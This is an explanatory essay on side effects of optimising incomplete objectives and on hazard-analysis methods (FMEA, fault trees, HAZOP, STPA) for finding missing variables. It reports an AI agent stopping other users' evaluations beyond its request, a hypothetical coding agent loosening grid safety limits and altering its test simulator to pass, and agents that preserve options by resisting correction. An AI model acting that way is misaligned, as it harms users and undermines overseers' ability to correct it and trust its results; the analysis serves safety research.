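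Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) conclude in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that if no fault in a system needs more than n variables to trigger it, testing every combination of n variables is effectively as good as testing everything. They exclude software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events. The exclusion matters for Mars Polar Lander, whose fault appeared only if a sensor signalled contact and then stopped before the lander descended to 40 m. Engineers could have tested every combination of sensor reading and altitude without seeing the fault if they had restarted the software for each test.

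A more basic objection is that the studies can count only variables that someone has listed. A failure that depends on two recorded settings and an unrecorded temperature looks like an intermittent failure of two variables. Failure reports also cover only faults that people have encountered, so a fault that needs eight unusual conditions at once may be missing because it has not happened yet. The limit of six therefore describes known faults in listed variables, and gives little reason to expect that hazards in the physical world involve so few variables.

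Even with a complete set of tests, somebody must decide what the right results are. For the A320, a test might have combined one compressed strut with wheels that were not spinning. The spoilers would have stayed locked, as the specification required, so the software would have passed. Hazard analysts can instead list combinations in a table and ask whether each one is dangerous, but they too can include only variables they have thought of.

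## What an optimiser does to variables its objective omits

In most of the accidents so far, something other than the software created the danger, as when Herzberg crossed the road in front of Uber's car. But an *optimiser*, a system that searches for the actions that score highest on its objective, can create danger itself, because pushing an omitted variable to an extreme may raise its score.

Suppose the warehouse's managers let planning software divide a 4 m aisle between carts and people on foot, and the software's only objective is to maximise pallets delivered per hour. Every extra half metre lets the carts pass each other faster, so the software gives them all 4 m and leaves people nowhere to walk. A random division would usually have left people some space.

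The argument that this will happen has three premises:

1. The objective ignores a variable, here the width of the walkway, so changing it costs nothing.
2. Changing the variable frees a resource, here floor space, for something the objective rewards.
3. The search is strong enough to find this trade.

If all three hold, the optimiser keeps making the trade until the variable reaches a limit or the trade stops paying.

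Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be highly undesirable if people care about one of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem as one of *side effects*. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. The designers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but they cannot foresee everything else the robot might damage. An objective that covers one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the rest, and the robot may then cause major disruption for a tiny advantage. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be harmful on average, because people have often already arranged their surroundings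 to suit themselves.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of what an optimiser does to a variable its objective omits. An agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses one point per step. A box blocks the short route, and pushing it aside leaves it stuck in a corner. A longer route keeps the box movable. A hidden score, which the agent never receives, subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner. Across the paper's test environments, two standard learning agents became good at earning the visible reward but did poorly on the hidden scores. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither agent had a mechanism for handling an incomplete objective.

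Damage to an omitted variable becomes predictable when causing it also improves the optimiser's score. *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* describes side effects as cases where the proxy objective is flat in some dimensions, so many states share the top score and most of them are bad by the designers' standards. A robot that was merely indifferent, choosing among those states at random, would break the vase only some of the time. But when breaking the vase also saves a step, the top-scoring states are the ones with a broken vase.

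### A model with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns the argument into a mathematical model. A state s consists of L attributes, each with a floor below which it cannot fall. The utility U(s) is people's satisfaction with the state, and a constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible. Both U and C increase with every attribute, so people want more of each, but more of one leaves less room for the others.

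A robot changes the state to maximise a proxy objective that refers to fewer than L attributes and increases with each one it refers to. Theorem 1 states that if the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the robot has settled on a state in which some unmentioned attribute is above its floor.
2. Lowering that attribute slightly loosens the constraint.
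3. The robot can use the slack to raise a mentioned attribute slightly.
4. The proxy ignores the first change and rewards the second, so the new state scores higher. The robot had therefore not finished optimising.

The proof does not depend on how the designers weight the attributes they mention, so better weights would not help.

The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and page space. Well-being is very hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure, so the proxy is just revenue plus engagement quality.

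Suppose each attribute starts at 5 and none can fall below zero. The squares add up to exactly 100 and the total utility is 20, the highest possible. If the system raises the two mentioned attributes equally and takes equally from the other two, the state changes as follows:

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
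| 5.5 | 4.44 | 11 | 19.89 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| 6.5 | 2.78 | 13 | 18.57 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first one-point increase in the proxy lowers utility by 0.11. The last 0.14 points lower it by 1.86, because by then the system is greatly reducing diversity and well-being for very small gains in revenue and engagement. A slightly weaker optimiser that stopped at a proxy value of 13 would have done about a quarter of the damage.

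Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start their example from a chronological or random ranking, with high diversity and well-being. Suppose those two are at 6.78 each and the attributes included in the proxy are at 2 each, for a total of 17.56. Optimising the proxy along the same path first raises the total to 20 and then lowers it, but the total does not fall below its starting value until the proxy has made 94% of its possible gain. Designers who checked before then would find the system better than the one it replaced.

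The loss also depends on how many attributes the proxy leaves out. The total ends at 17.32 when the proxy omits one attribute and at 10 when it omits three.

### How bad the result can get

In the example, the floor of zero limits the loss. Theorem 2 covers cases where an attribute can fall much further. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states at least that good is *compact*, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or worse than u.

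The condition holds if and only if omitting an attribute can reduce utility without limit. That is, for any proxy that omits an attribute and any utility level u, fully optimising the proxy brings utility down to u or below if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough.

The forward direction of the proof extends the trade in Theorem 1. Compactness guarantees that one of the states at least as good as u has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can lower an unmentioned attribute a little, raise a mentioned one and get a higher score. The new state scores higher than every state at least as good as u, so it must be worse than u. Any state with the maximum possible score scores at least as high as the new state, so it must also be worse than u.

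Extreme values are harmless when gains in one attribute fully make up for losses in another. Suppose there are only two attributes, utility is their sum, and the sum cannot exceed 10. The robot can lower one by a million and raise the other by a million, and people are as well off as before. This is implausible for most things people value, since a million units of revenue would not make up for losing a million units of well-being.

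Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this with a ratio they call the *sensitivity* of an attribute:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ).

The numerator is the utility gained from a little more of the attribute, and the denominator is the amount of the shared resource this uses. In the content example, the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). When revenue is at 7 and well-being at 1, a small amount of the resource would produce seven times as much utility if the system spent it on well-being rather than revenue. Compactness follows if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and every attribute always uses the resource at some minimum rate.

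### Where the premises fail

Some omitted variables share no resource with the objective. The warehouse software cannot deliver more pallets by changing their colour, so it has no incentive to change it. The model assumes that attributes compete by making C increase with every one of them. Designers of a real system have to examine what the optimiser could gain from changing each variable, and they can do this only for variables they have thought of.

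Attributes can also improve together. Clearing debris from the aisles lets the carts go faster and makes walking safer, even if the objective includes only deliveries. In the model, this is possible while some resources are still unused. Once the aisles are clear, the remaining ways to speed up deliveries may include taking space from people. *Classifying specification problems* makes a similar point about proxies that correlate with the true objective under normal circumstances but not when a system maximises them. A successful trial under moderate optimisation is therefore weak evidence about stronger optimisation.

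Another possibility is to give the system a modest target. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* considers a factory that could make 10 widgets by conventional methods, 15 by efficient ones, or 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry. A system that maximises production has a reason to dominate the industry. A system with a target of 15 seems to have no such reason, since efficient methods are enough.

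But production varies from day to day. If v is the number of widgets and the system loses (v − 15)² points, its expected loss is

variance of v + (average of v − 15)².

Efficient methods make the second term zero, but the system can still reduce the variance. It might build spare capacity, take control of its suppliers or remove people who could interrupt production. The system therefore pushes the variance itself to an extreme.

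This shows that an incentive exists, but not how large it is. If production has a standard deviation of 2 widgets, the expected loss is 4 points, so eliminating all variation gains at most 4 points. A modest penalty for using resources could outweigh that gain, whereas a system with an unlimited production target can always gain more. A bounded target is therefore safer, provided the objective also penalises drastic ways of meeting it. However, the designers can penalise the use of only those resources they have listed.

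### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that making a proxy complete enough to be safe under even a very strong optimiser could take an impractical amount of information. Their analysis covers objectives, hand-written or learned from data, that score outcomes rather than the actions that lead to them. Omitting a variable is one way such an objective can be wrong.

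In their model, the danger comes from competence. They compare a humanoid robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second will rearrange the world to suit its objective, probably with terrible results. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes.

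Another hypothetical example involves a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective counts power cuts and checks that the code passes simulated safety tests. Most power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent can reduce the count by loosening the limits, and can pass the tests by altering the simulator. The objective omits the grid's real margin against a major failure, so the agent reduces that margin to improve its score.

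Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about the designers' preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

information ≥ D/p.

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D is larger when safe outcomes are rarer. Roughly, the designers must identify a safe outcome. They also need about 1/p alternatives, because the agent may be unable to reach the first.

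The minimum depends heavily on these numbers. In a simplified version of the model, suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, p is one in a million, and the designers want at least an even chance of a safe outcome. D is then about 4 bits, and the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be easy to provide. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that the agent might need millions or billions of alternatives.

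The theorem also assumes that knowing whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. People's preferences are usually more regular, since someone who dislikes one kind of blackout will probably dislike others. A second version of the theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the minimum can still be very large, because all the outcomes in a group may be out of reach at once. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The result therefore gives reason to doubt that designers can write a complete objective in advance, but does not prove that they cannot.

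The same paper also contains a more hopeful theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call *Goldilocks' Law*. Under a mild condition, even a proxy that contains very little information can improve on harmless random behaviour if something limits how strongly the agent optimises it. Developers already use such limits when they train a language model to stay close to an earlier version of itself, or when they stop training early. The theorem guarantees that a suitable combination of proxy and limit exists, but it does not identify one. In the content example that starts with low revenue, the best place to stop is where all four attributes equal 5. The proxy rises steadily through that point, so designers watching only the proxy would not know when to stop.

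Strong optimisation can cause the same kind of failure as an omission when the objective includes every variable but weights one wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses an agent that waits in a neutral state, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state and reaches a valuable goal, after which it must wait again. Suppose the wait averages 100 steps and the three states are worth 0, −1 and 20. The intended cycle earns about 0.19 per step. If the designers mistakenly score the intermediate state at 1 because it leads to the goal, the agent can earn 1 per step by staying there forever, while the cycle earns only 0.21. By the designers' true values, staying there earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

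### A language-model agent that stopped everyone's jobs

Language-model agents carry out tasks by writing commands and code. Their instructions are often only a few sentences long and cannot mention everything the user wants left alone. The 2026 *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic's report on testing one of its models, describes one resulting accident. A researcher asked an earlier version of the model to end a particular evaluation that was running on a server but no longer producing useful results. In doing so, the model also ended all similar evaluations, including other users'.

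This was a side effect, because the request was about one job and the damage was to others. It was not a pure omission, because the model had been specifically warned to be careful about this. The model may have stopped everything because that was easier than stopping one job, as the optimisation argument would predict. Or it may have misjudged what its command would affect, in which case it made no trade-off.

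*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, 13 of them from the report on Mythos Preview. METR selected the incidents from its own tests, public documents and companies, so the catalogue cannot show how often they happen. Test results give some idea of the trend. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the final Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time on a test for destructive actions, compared with 25.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. In another test, which resampled transcripts from a coding tool with part of the model's response already filled in, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for Claude Opus 4.6.

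These figures do not fit a simple prediction that more capable models cause more side effects, but the trend has not been steady. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, from June, reports that the model occasionally took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals, at a somewhat higher rate than Claude Opus 4.8. Measurements of its internal activity indicated that in some cases it represented those actions as transgressive while taking them, so the relevant information was present in the model but did not prevent the action. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that this model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. This progress may or may not extend to harms that nobody mentioned.

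The theorems do not apply directly to such models. Marklund and colleagues point out that developers usually stop training a model before deploying it, so it is not explicitly optimising an objective during use. They leave open the question of when such a model behaves as if it were optimising one.

### Holding unmentioned attributes fixed

One remedy is to let the robot improve the attributes its proxy mentions only in ways that leave the others unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this works if the proxy equals the true utility computed with every unmentioned attribute at its starting value. Any gain on the proxy is then an equal gain in utility.

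The restriction can also prevent improvements. In the content example with high diversity and well-being, holding those two at 6.78 makes it impossible to raise revenue plus engagement quality. The total stays at 17.56, although 20 is possible.

This method needs its own list of variables for the robot to hold fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the set of unmentioned attributes is presumably large and unknown. Still, this list is easier to write than a complete objective, because the designers do not have to decide how much each item matters. Whitelisting has a similar advantage.

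### Updating the objective

Another remedy is for people to inspect the state at regular intervals and either replace the proxy or switch the robot off. In the worst case, though, the robot destroys a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one before anyone can respond. With this remedy alone, the best result people can guarantee is therefore no gain, which they get by switching the robot off immediately.

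The guarantee improves if the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an unmentioned attribute only as far as it needs to for the sake of a mentioned one. At each inspection, people choose the attributes with the highest sensitivities for the new proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, close enough to the current state, any efficient gain on this proxy also increases true utility. (For this result and those below, they assume that U and C are smooth, with U concave and C convex.)

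The "close enough" requirement means that the robot's maximum speed multiplied by the time between inspections must be smaller than the region in which the guarantee holds. In the content example, suppose revenue and engagement quality have each risen to 4 and are still rising by 0.1 per hour. If people inspect the system once a day, both reach 6.4 before anyone changes the proxy, and total utility falls from 19.66 to 18.81. With hourly inspections, they pass 5 by at most 0.1, and total utility stays just below 20. A system that works ten times as fast needs inspections ten times as often. People must also be able to change the system's objective without its interference.

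Updating can be combined with holding other attributes fixed. At each step, the proxy includes only the most sensitive and the least sensitive attribute, and the robot leaves everything else unchanged. Starting from 2, 2, 6.78 and 6.78, it can first trade diversity for revenue until both equal 5, and then do the same with well-being and engagement quality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this procedure converges to the best possible state, even though the robot's objective never includes more than two attributes.

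The robot's list can thus be short, but people must compare all the attributes, including those the robot does not know about, to find the most sensitive ones. In practice, people may notice harm they had not listed, as a worker would notice that the walkway had disappeared. This helps only if the harm is visible and still reversible at the next inspection. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could also ask about outcomes it is uncertain of, or learn preferences from people's feedback while it works.

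### Penalising impact

Whitelisting is one kind of impact penalty, but others do not need a list of permitted changes. The simplest penalises the distance between the present state and the initial one. Amodei and colleagues reject this because it would cause the same clinginess as whitelisting, and suggest comparing the outcome instead with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing.

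"Doing nothing" is hard to define as a baseline. If a robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly stopping all its motors may be dangerous. Leike and colleagues point out that doing nothing may also lead to a bad outcome. A robot that puts out a fire changes the future a great deal, so a penalty for departing from that baseline would discourage it. The robot might even complete its task and then undo the benefits to return the world to the baseline.

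Penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings also has problems. One measure of that influence, *empowerment*, is how much information the robot's possible actions carry about the future state. Amodei and colleagues note that a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit, because the robot can either press it or not. A robot penalised for empowerment could also break a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

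Two later methods measure what the robot could still achieve. *Relative reachability* penalises it for losing easy access to states it could otherwise have reached. *Attainable utility preservation* gives it a set of additional goals and penalises changes in its ability to achieve them. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, write the second method as

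R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × the average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where R is the ordinary reward, ∅ means doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the most reward the robot could eventually collect for additional goal i after that action. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a robot gains 2 points by taking a shortcut that breaks a vase. The robot has four additional goals, two of which require an intact vase and are worth 10 points each. Breaking the vase reduces those two values from 10 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged, so the average change is 5. With λ = 1, the penalty is 5 points and the robot takes the longer route, but with λ = 0.2 the penalty is only 1 point and it breaks the vase. The designer does not have to specify that vases matter, and the additional goals can be random. Turner and colleagues report that both methods reduced side effects in the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues.

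Turner and colleagues also explain why preserving options might be sensible. They model a designer who will reveal the true objective later. Until then, the best policy balances expected reward against the ability to pursue a range of possible objectives. But an agent that preserves its own options may resist correction, because correction would stop it from pursuing its present goal. They avoid this problem by assuming that the designer's message always gets through and that the agent follows the new objective.

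Impact penalties still need a list of state variables. Leike and colleagues think the distance-based versions are likely to be sensitive to which variables are chosen, and Amodei and colleagues note that this choice could determine whether a spinning fan counts as constant or constantly changing. The additional goals in attainable utility preservation are also functions of the state. If the state does not record whether a hard drive holds data, erasing the drive does not change the values of these goals, so there is no penalty, as with whitelisting.

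## How hazard analysis searches for missing variables

Impact penalties, shields and safety filters all depend on a prewritten list of variables. Engineers looked for gaps in such lists long before machine learning, using *hazard analysis*, a family of procedures for working out in advance how a system could cause harm. Four of these procedures are widely used, and each starts the search at a different point.

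*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) uses the example of a controller that opens and closes the doors of a passenger train. Suppose the first design has a speed sensor, a sensor that detects anyone in the doorway, a motor and the controller. The controller opens the doors whenever the train stops, and closes them when the doorway is clear and the train is due to leave. It has no information about whether there is a platform outside. If the train stops at a red signal on a bridge, the doors open over the drop even though no component has failed. An analysis of this design should lead the engineers to the missing variable, which is whether the train is aligned with a platform.

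### Failure mode and effects analysis: upward from the components

*Failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA) begins with a list of parts. For each part, the analysts write down the ways it could fail, trace the effects of each failure up to the whole system, and grade their severity. Part of the worksheet for the train doors might look like this:

| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
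| Speed sensor | Reads zero while the train is moving | The doors open between stations | Catastrophic |
| Speed sensor | Never reads zero | The doors stay shut, even in a fire | Catastrophic |
| Doorway sensor | Misses a person | The doors close on someone | Critical |
| Motor | Jams | One door stays shut | Marginal |

The worksheet shows that a single faulty speed sensor could kill someone, which is a good reason to fit a second one. It does not show that the design fails to check whether the train is aligned with the platform, because there is no alignment sensor that could fail, and every part is working when the doors open on the bridge.

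The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) states these limits. It describes the analysis as covering all probable failures "within specified ground rules", which include the smallest parts to examine and what counts as a failure. The standard also excludes software. The department withdrew it in 1998, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *FMEA/FMECA* guidance includes a sample worksheet with columns based on it.

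Thomas pictures failures and accidents as two overlapping circles. Many failures are harmless, so analysts spend time on them without improving safety. Some accidents involve no failure, so a search for failures misses them.

### Fault tree analysis: downward from an accident

*Fault tree analysis* begins with one accident, the *top event*. The analysts write down what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and join them with AND (all must happen) or OR (any one is enough). For the train doors:

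- **A passenger falls from the train.** This requires both of the following:
  - A passenger steps through the doorway.
  - The doors are open when stepping out is dangerous. Any of these is enough:
    - The speed sensor reads zero while the train is moving.
    - The motor runs without a command.
    - The train stops away from a platform.

The analysts can use the finished tree to identify the *minimal cut sets*, which are the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. In one of these, the train stops away from a platform and a passenger steps out. This cut set involves no failed part, and it shows that the missing variable is whether the train is at a platform.

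However, the tree includes that branch only if somebody thought of it. As Thomas points out, people search for causes in their heads, and the tree records the result. For example, a 1983 tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system left out the possibility that the air traffic controller does not notice an alert.

Leaving out a branch also distorts any probability engineers calculate from the tree. Suppose the speed sensor wrongly reads zero on one trip in a million, the motor never runs by itself, and trains stop between stations on one trip in a hundred. Without the branch for stops between stations, the tree gives a one-in-a-million chance per trip that the doors open dangerously, which is about 10,000 times too low.

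According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods before the Challenger accident, and its use of fault trees grew afterwards. The handbook warns that a fault tree covers one top event and only the faults that the analyst considers realistic, so it does not model all possible failures.

Because the tree covers only one top event, a repair based on it can cause a different accident. If the engineers respond to this tree by letting the doors open only at a platform, they will trap passengers if a train catches fire in a tunnel. That accident belongs in a different tree, which the engineers will draw only if they have listed it as a top event.

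### HAZOP: guide words and parameters

Imperial Chemical Industries developed the *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) in 1964 for chemical plants. A team starts with a detailed design and a description of what each part should do. It chooses parameters, such as flow or temperature, and combines them with guide words such as *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse* and *other than*. Each combination suggests a deviation from the intended behaviour, and the team decides whether it would be dangerous and what could cause it.

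For the train, suppose the parameter is door opening and the intended behaviour is "the doors open when the train stops at a platform":

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The doors stay shut | Passengers cannot get out |
| More | The doors stay open after the train starts | Someone falls out |
| Less | The doors open only partway | Passengers escape a fire too slowly |
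| Reverse | The doors close instead of opening | They hit someone stepping out |
| Other than | The doors open somewhere other than a platform | Someone falls onto the track |

The last row reveals the missing variable even if nobody imagines a red signal on a bridge, but only because the description includes the words "at a platform". The first design's description would more likely read "the doors open when the train stops". Opening on the bridge would then be intended behaviour, so it wouldn't count as a deviation. HAZOP can therefore miss a variable that was left out of the description it starts with.

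Thomas adds that HAZOP needs a fairly detailed design, so teams usually apply it after the important decisions have been made, when they can only make small changes or add protective equipment. Examining one parameter at a time can also hide problems that arise only when several interact.

### STPA: from losses to control actions

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) comes from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook for practitioners, divide it into four steps:

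1. Define the *losses* to avoid, such as an injury, and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment.
2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows each controller (a person or a machine), its commands and the feedback it receives.
3. Identify the *unsafe control actions*, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context.
4. Work out *loss scenarios*, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe one might not have its intended effect.

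For the train doors, the losses are that someone falls out, is hit by a closing door or is trapped in an emergency. Thomas lists three hazards:

- The doors close on a person in the doorway.
- The doors open while the train is moving or not in a station.
- People cannot get out in an emergency.

The second step includes describing each controller's *process model*, its internal picture of what it controls, made up of a few variables and their possible values. Leveson and Thomas derive these variables from the controller's responsibilities. In their example, an aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it needs a variable for whether the aircraft is skidding and feedback, such as wheel speed, to set it. By the same reasoning, a controller that must keep a train's doors shut when it is not at a platform needs a variable for whether the train is aligned with the platform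 and something to measure that alignment, perhaps a beacon beside the track.

In the third step, analysts consider four ways a command can be unsafe. The controller may fail to give it, give it when doing so is dangerous, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.

### The context table for "open doors"

An analyst can't judge any of these from the command alone, since opening the doors is safe in some contexts and deadly in others. Thomas therefore builds a *context table* with a row for each combination of values in the process model. Three two-valued variables give eight rows. "Emergency" means a condition in which people need to leave the train.

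| Row | Train | At a platform | Emergency | Is opening hazardous? | Is staying shut hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moving | Yes | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| 2 | Moving | Yes | No | **Yes** | No |
| 3 | Moving | No | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| 4 | Moving | No | No | **Yes** | No |
| 5 | Stopped | Yes | Yes | No, if prompt | **Yes** |
| 6 | Stopped | Yes | No | No | Only if someone is caught in the doorway |
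| 7 | Stopped | No | Yes | No, if prompt | **Yes** |
| 8 | Stopped | No | No | **Yes** | No |

Opening the doors is hazardous in five rows and safe in three. The first design opens them in the three safe rows, 5 to 7, but also in row 8, which is hazardous.

When analysts want to answer "it depends", a variable is probably missing. Rows 5, 6 and 7 all depend on something outside the three columns. In rows 5 and 7, opening the doors is safe only if it happens soon enough, so the controller also has to track how long the train has been stopped. In row 6, whether the doors may stay shut depends on whether they have closed on someone, which would need a fourth column.

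### Deleting a column

Suppose the engineers had never thought of the platform. The table would have four rows, each covering two of the original ones:

| Train | Emergency | Original rows | Is opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Yes | 1 and 3 | Yes in both |
| Moving | No | 2 and 4 | Yes in both |
| Stopped | Yes | 5 and 7 | No in both |
| Stopped | No | 6 and 8 | No in row 6, **yes in row 8** |

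Three of the four merged rows still have a single right answer. The last is a contaminated fiber, which combines hazardous and non-hazardous cases. Engineers filling in this shorter table would probably picture an ordinary stop at a station and mark the last row "not hazardous". Every cell would then have an entry, and nothing in the table would show that the platform variable was missing.

Each variable does a different amount of work:

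| Deleted variable | Rows that merge | Merged rows with no single right answer about opening |
|---|---|---|
| At a platform | 1+3, 2+4, 5+7, 6+8 | 6+8 |
| Emergency | 1+2, 3+4, 5+6, 7+8 | 7+8 |
| Train moving | 1+5, 2+6, 3+7, 4+8 | 1+5, 2+6, 3+7 |

Without the platform variable, the controller could avoid falls by opening the doors only in emergencies. This would be safe as long as nobody was caught in the doorway, but passengers could not get on or off in normal service. Without the emergency variable, the controller has no safe option when the train is stopped away from a platform, because opening the doors risks falls on an ordinary day and keeping them shut is hazardous in a fire. Engineers who add only the platform variable to the first design would therefore exchange the risk of falls for the risk of trapping passengers in an emergency.

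### Deriving the variables from the hazards

The choice of columns limits how good the table can be, and Thomas takes the columns from the wording of the hazards. The hazard of doors closing on a person gives the state of the doorway. Doors opening "while the train is moving or not in a station" gives the train's motion and position, and people being unable to get out in an emergency gives whether there is an emergency.

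For larger systems, he breaks the first variables down into more detailed ones. For example, a machine that treats tumours with protons may irradiate the wrong part of the patient. This hazard gives two variables, the area that the beam is about to hit and the areas it must not hit. The first depends on the patient's position and the beam's target. The patient's position depends on where the table is and how the patient is lying on it, and the target depends on the beam's energy, shape and trajectory. Engineers can then trace each detailed variable back to a hazard.

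This also gives a simple way to check an existing design for omissions. The controller's process model must contain every variable that appears in a hazardous context. The contexts for opening the doors include motion, platform and emergency. The first design has only motion and the state of the doorway, so platform and emergency are missing.

Thomas writes a hazardous control action as

(SC, T, CA, Co),

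where SC is the source controller, T is "provided" or "not provided", CA is the control action and Co is the context. One example is (door controller, provided, open doors, train is moving). Given lists of controllers, commands, variables and values, software can generate every combination. The door controller has four commands: open, stop opening, close and stop closing. With two types and eight contexts, this makes 64 candidates, and the engineers then cross out the harmless ones.

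Thomas argues that the engineers never have to add anything at this stage because the list already includes every hazardous action, but this is true only for the variables they started with. If the platform variable had been missing, the software would have produced 32 candidates, and the engineers could not have distinguished a stop on a bridge from a stop at a station by crossing candidates out.

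The same notation yields requirements. Let R(Co) be true if the controller must give the command in context Co. Then:

- If giving the command in Co causes a hazard, R(Co) must be false.
- If withholding it in Co causes a hazard, R(Co) must be true.

When both conditions apply to the same context, no rule can satisfy both, and software can flag the conflict. Thomas treats such conflicts as design problems, but some may be signs of a missing variable. For example, in a table without the emergency column, "stopped away from a platform" produces a conflict if the analysts consider both normal operation and a fire, and adding the column removes the conflict.

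Other conflicts are real dilemmas. If a moving train is on fire, opening the doors may kill people, and so may keeping them shut. Thomas suggests changing the design so that passengers can move to another carriage while the train brakes. However, his own tables show how much the automatic check depends on human judgement. He lists keeping the doors shut as not hazardous whenever the train is moving, so the check would not flag this conflict, even though he describes it in the text.

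A more realistic example is a valve on the main steam line of a nuclear power plant. Closing the valve contains certain leaks, but it also removes a way of cooling the reactor. The context table has four variables: the conditions of a steam generator tube, the feedwater pipe and the steam line, and whether other systems can provide enough cooling. In seven of the 16 contexts, there is a leak and too little backup cooling, so both closing the valve and leaving it open are hazardous. Thomas provisionally assumes that leaving the valve open may be best after a tube rupture if backup cooling is inadequate, and says that experts should review this assumption.

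An engineer could easily have overlooked the backup cooling variable, because it describes other equipment rather than the leak. Without it, seven contexts in which closing the valve is right would merge with seven in which closing it is hazardous. Thomas included it by considering what the valve does besides containing leaks. This took knowledge of the plant that the wording of a hazard might not provide.

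### From unsafe actions to their causes

Knowing that a command would be unsafe does not explain why a controller might give it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, replaces a fairly informal search for causes with four classes of scenario, which together cover the loop from controller to controlled process and back. For the command to open the doors on the bridge, they are:

| Class | What happens | Possible cause |
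|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The input correctly shows that there is no platform, but the controller opens the doors | The controller opens the doors at every stop |
| Unsafe feedback | There is no platform, but the input does not adequately show this | No sensor measures alignment |
| Unsafe execution of commands | The controller does not tell the doors to open, but the motor receives a command to open | A command from the last station arrives late |
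| Unsafe behaviour of the process | The motor receives no command, but the doors open | A passenger forces them |

For each class, the analysts look for causes both with and without a failure. They propose solutions to the broad scenarios first, then turn to more detailed versions if necessary. One standard solution is to add a variable to the process model.

The second class is the most useful for finding omissions because analysts must compare the true state with the controller's inputs. They have to consider this class even if the design has no relevant sensor, whereas an FMEA table has no row for a sensor that does not exist. Leveson and Thomas had already listed feedback that does not exist as a possible cause, so the newer procedure mainly makes that cause harder to skip.

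Thomas demonstrates the procedure on Mars Polar Lander, where the unsafe action is shutting down the engines while the lander is in the air. In the first class, the touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is still airborne, but the engines shut down anyway. This suggests requiring the software to keep the engines running unless the landing signal is active. The lander's software lacked that requirement and acted on an old false signal. The example shows that the procedure can describe the fault. It is weak evidence that analysts would have found the fault in time, because Thomas already knew how the mission had ended.

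The same presentation lists 14 applications, from spacecraft to driver-assistance software, and reports that the procedure found overlooked scenarios in all of them. This is the developer's own account, and it does not show how many scenarios the procedure missed. Thomas also acknowledges that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach.

### What each method takes as given

Whether an analysis finds the platform depends on what the analysts had written down before they started:

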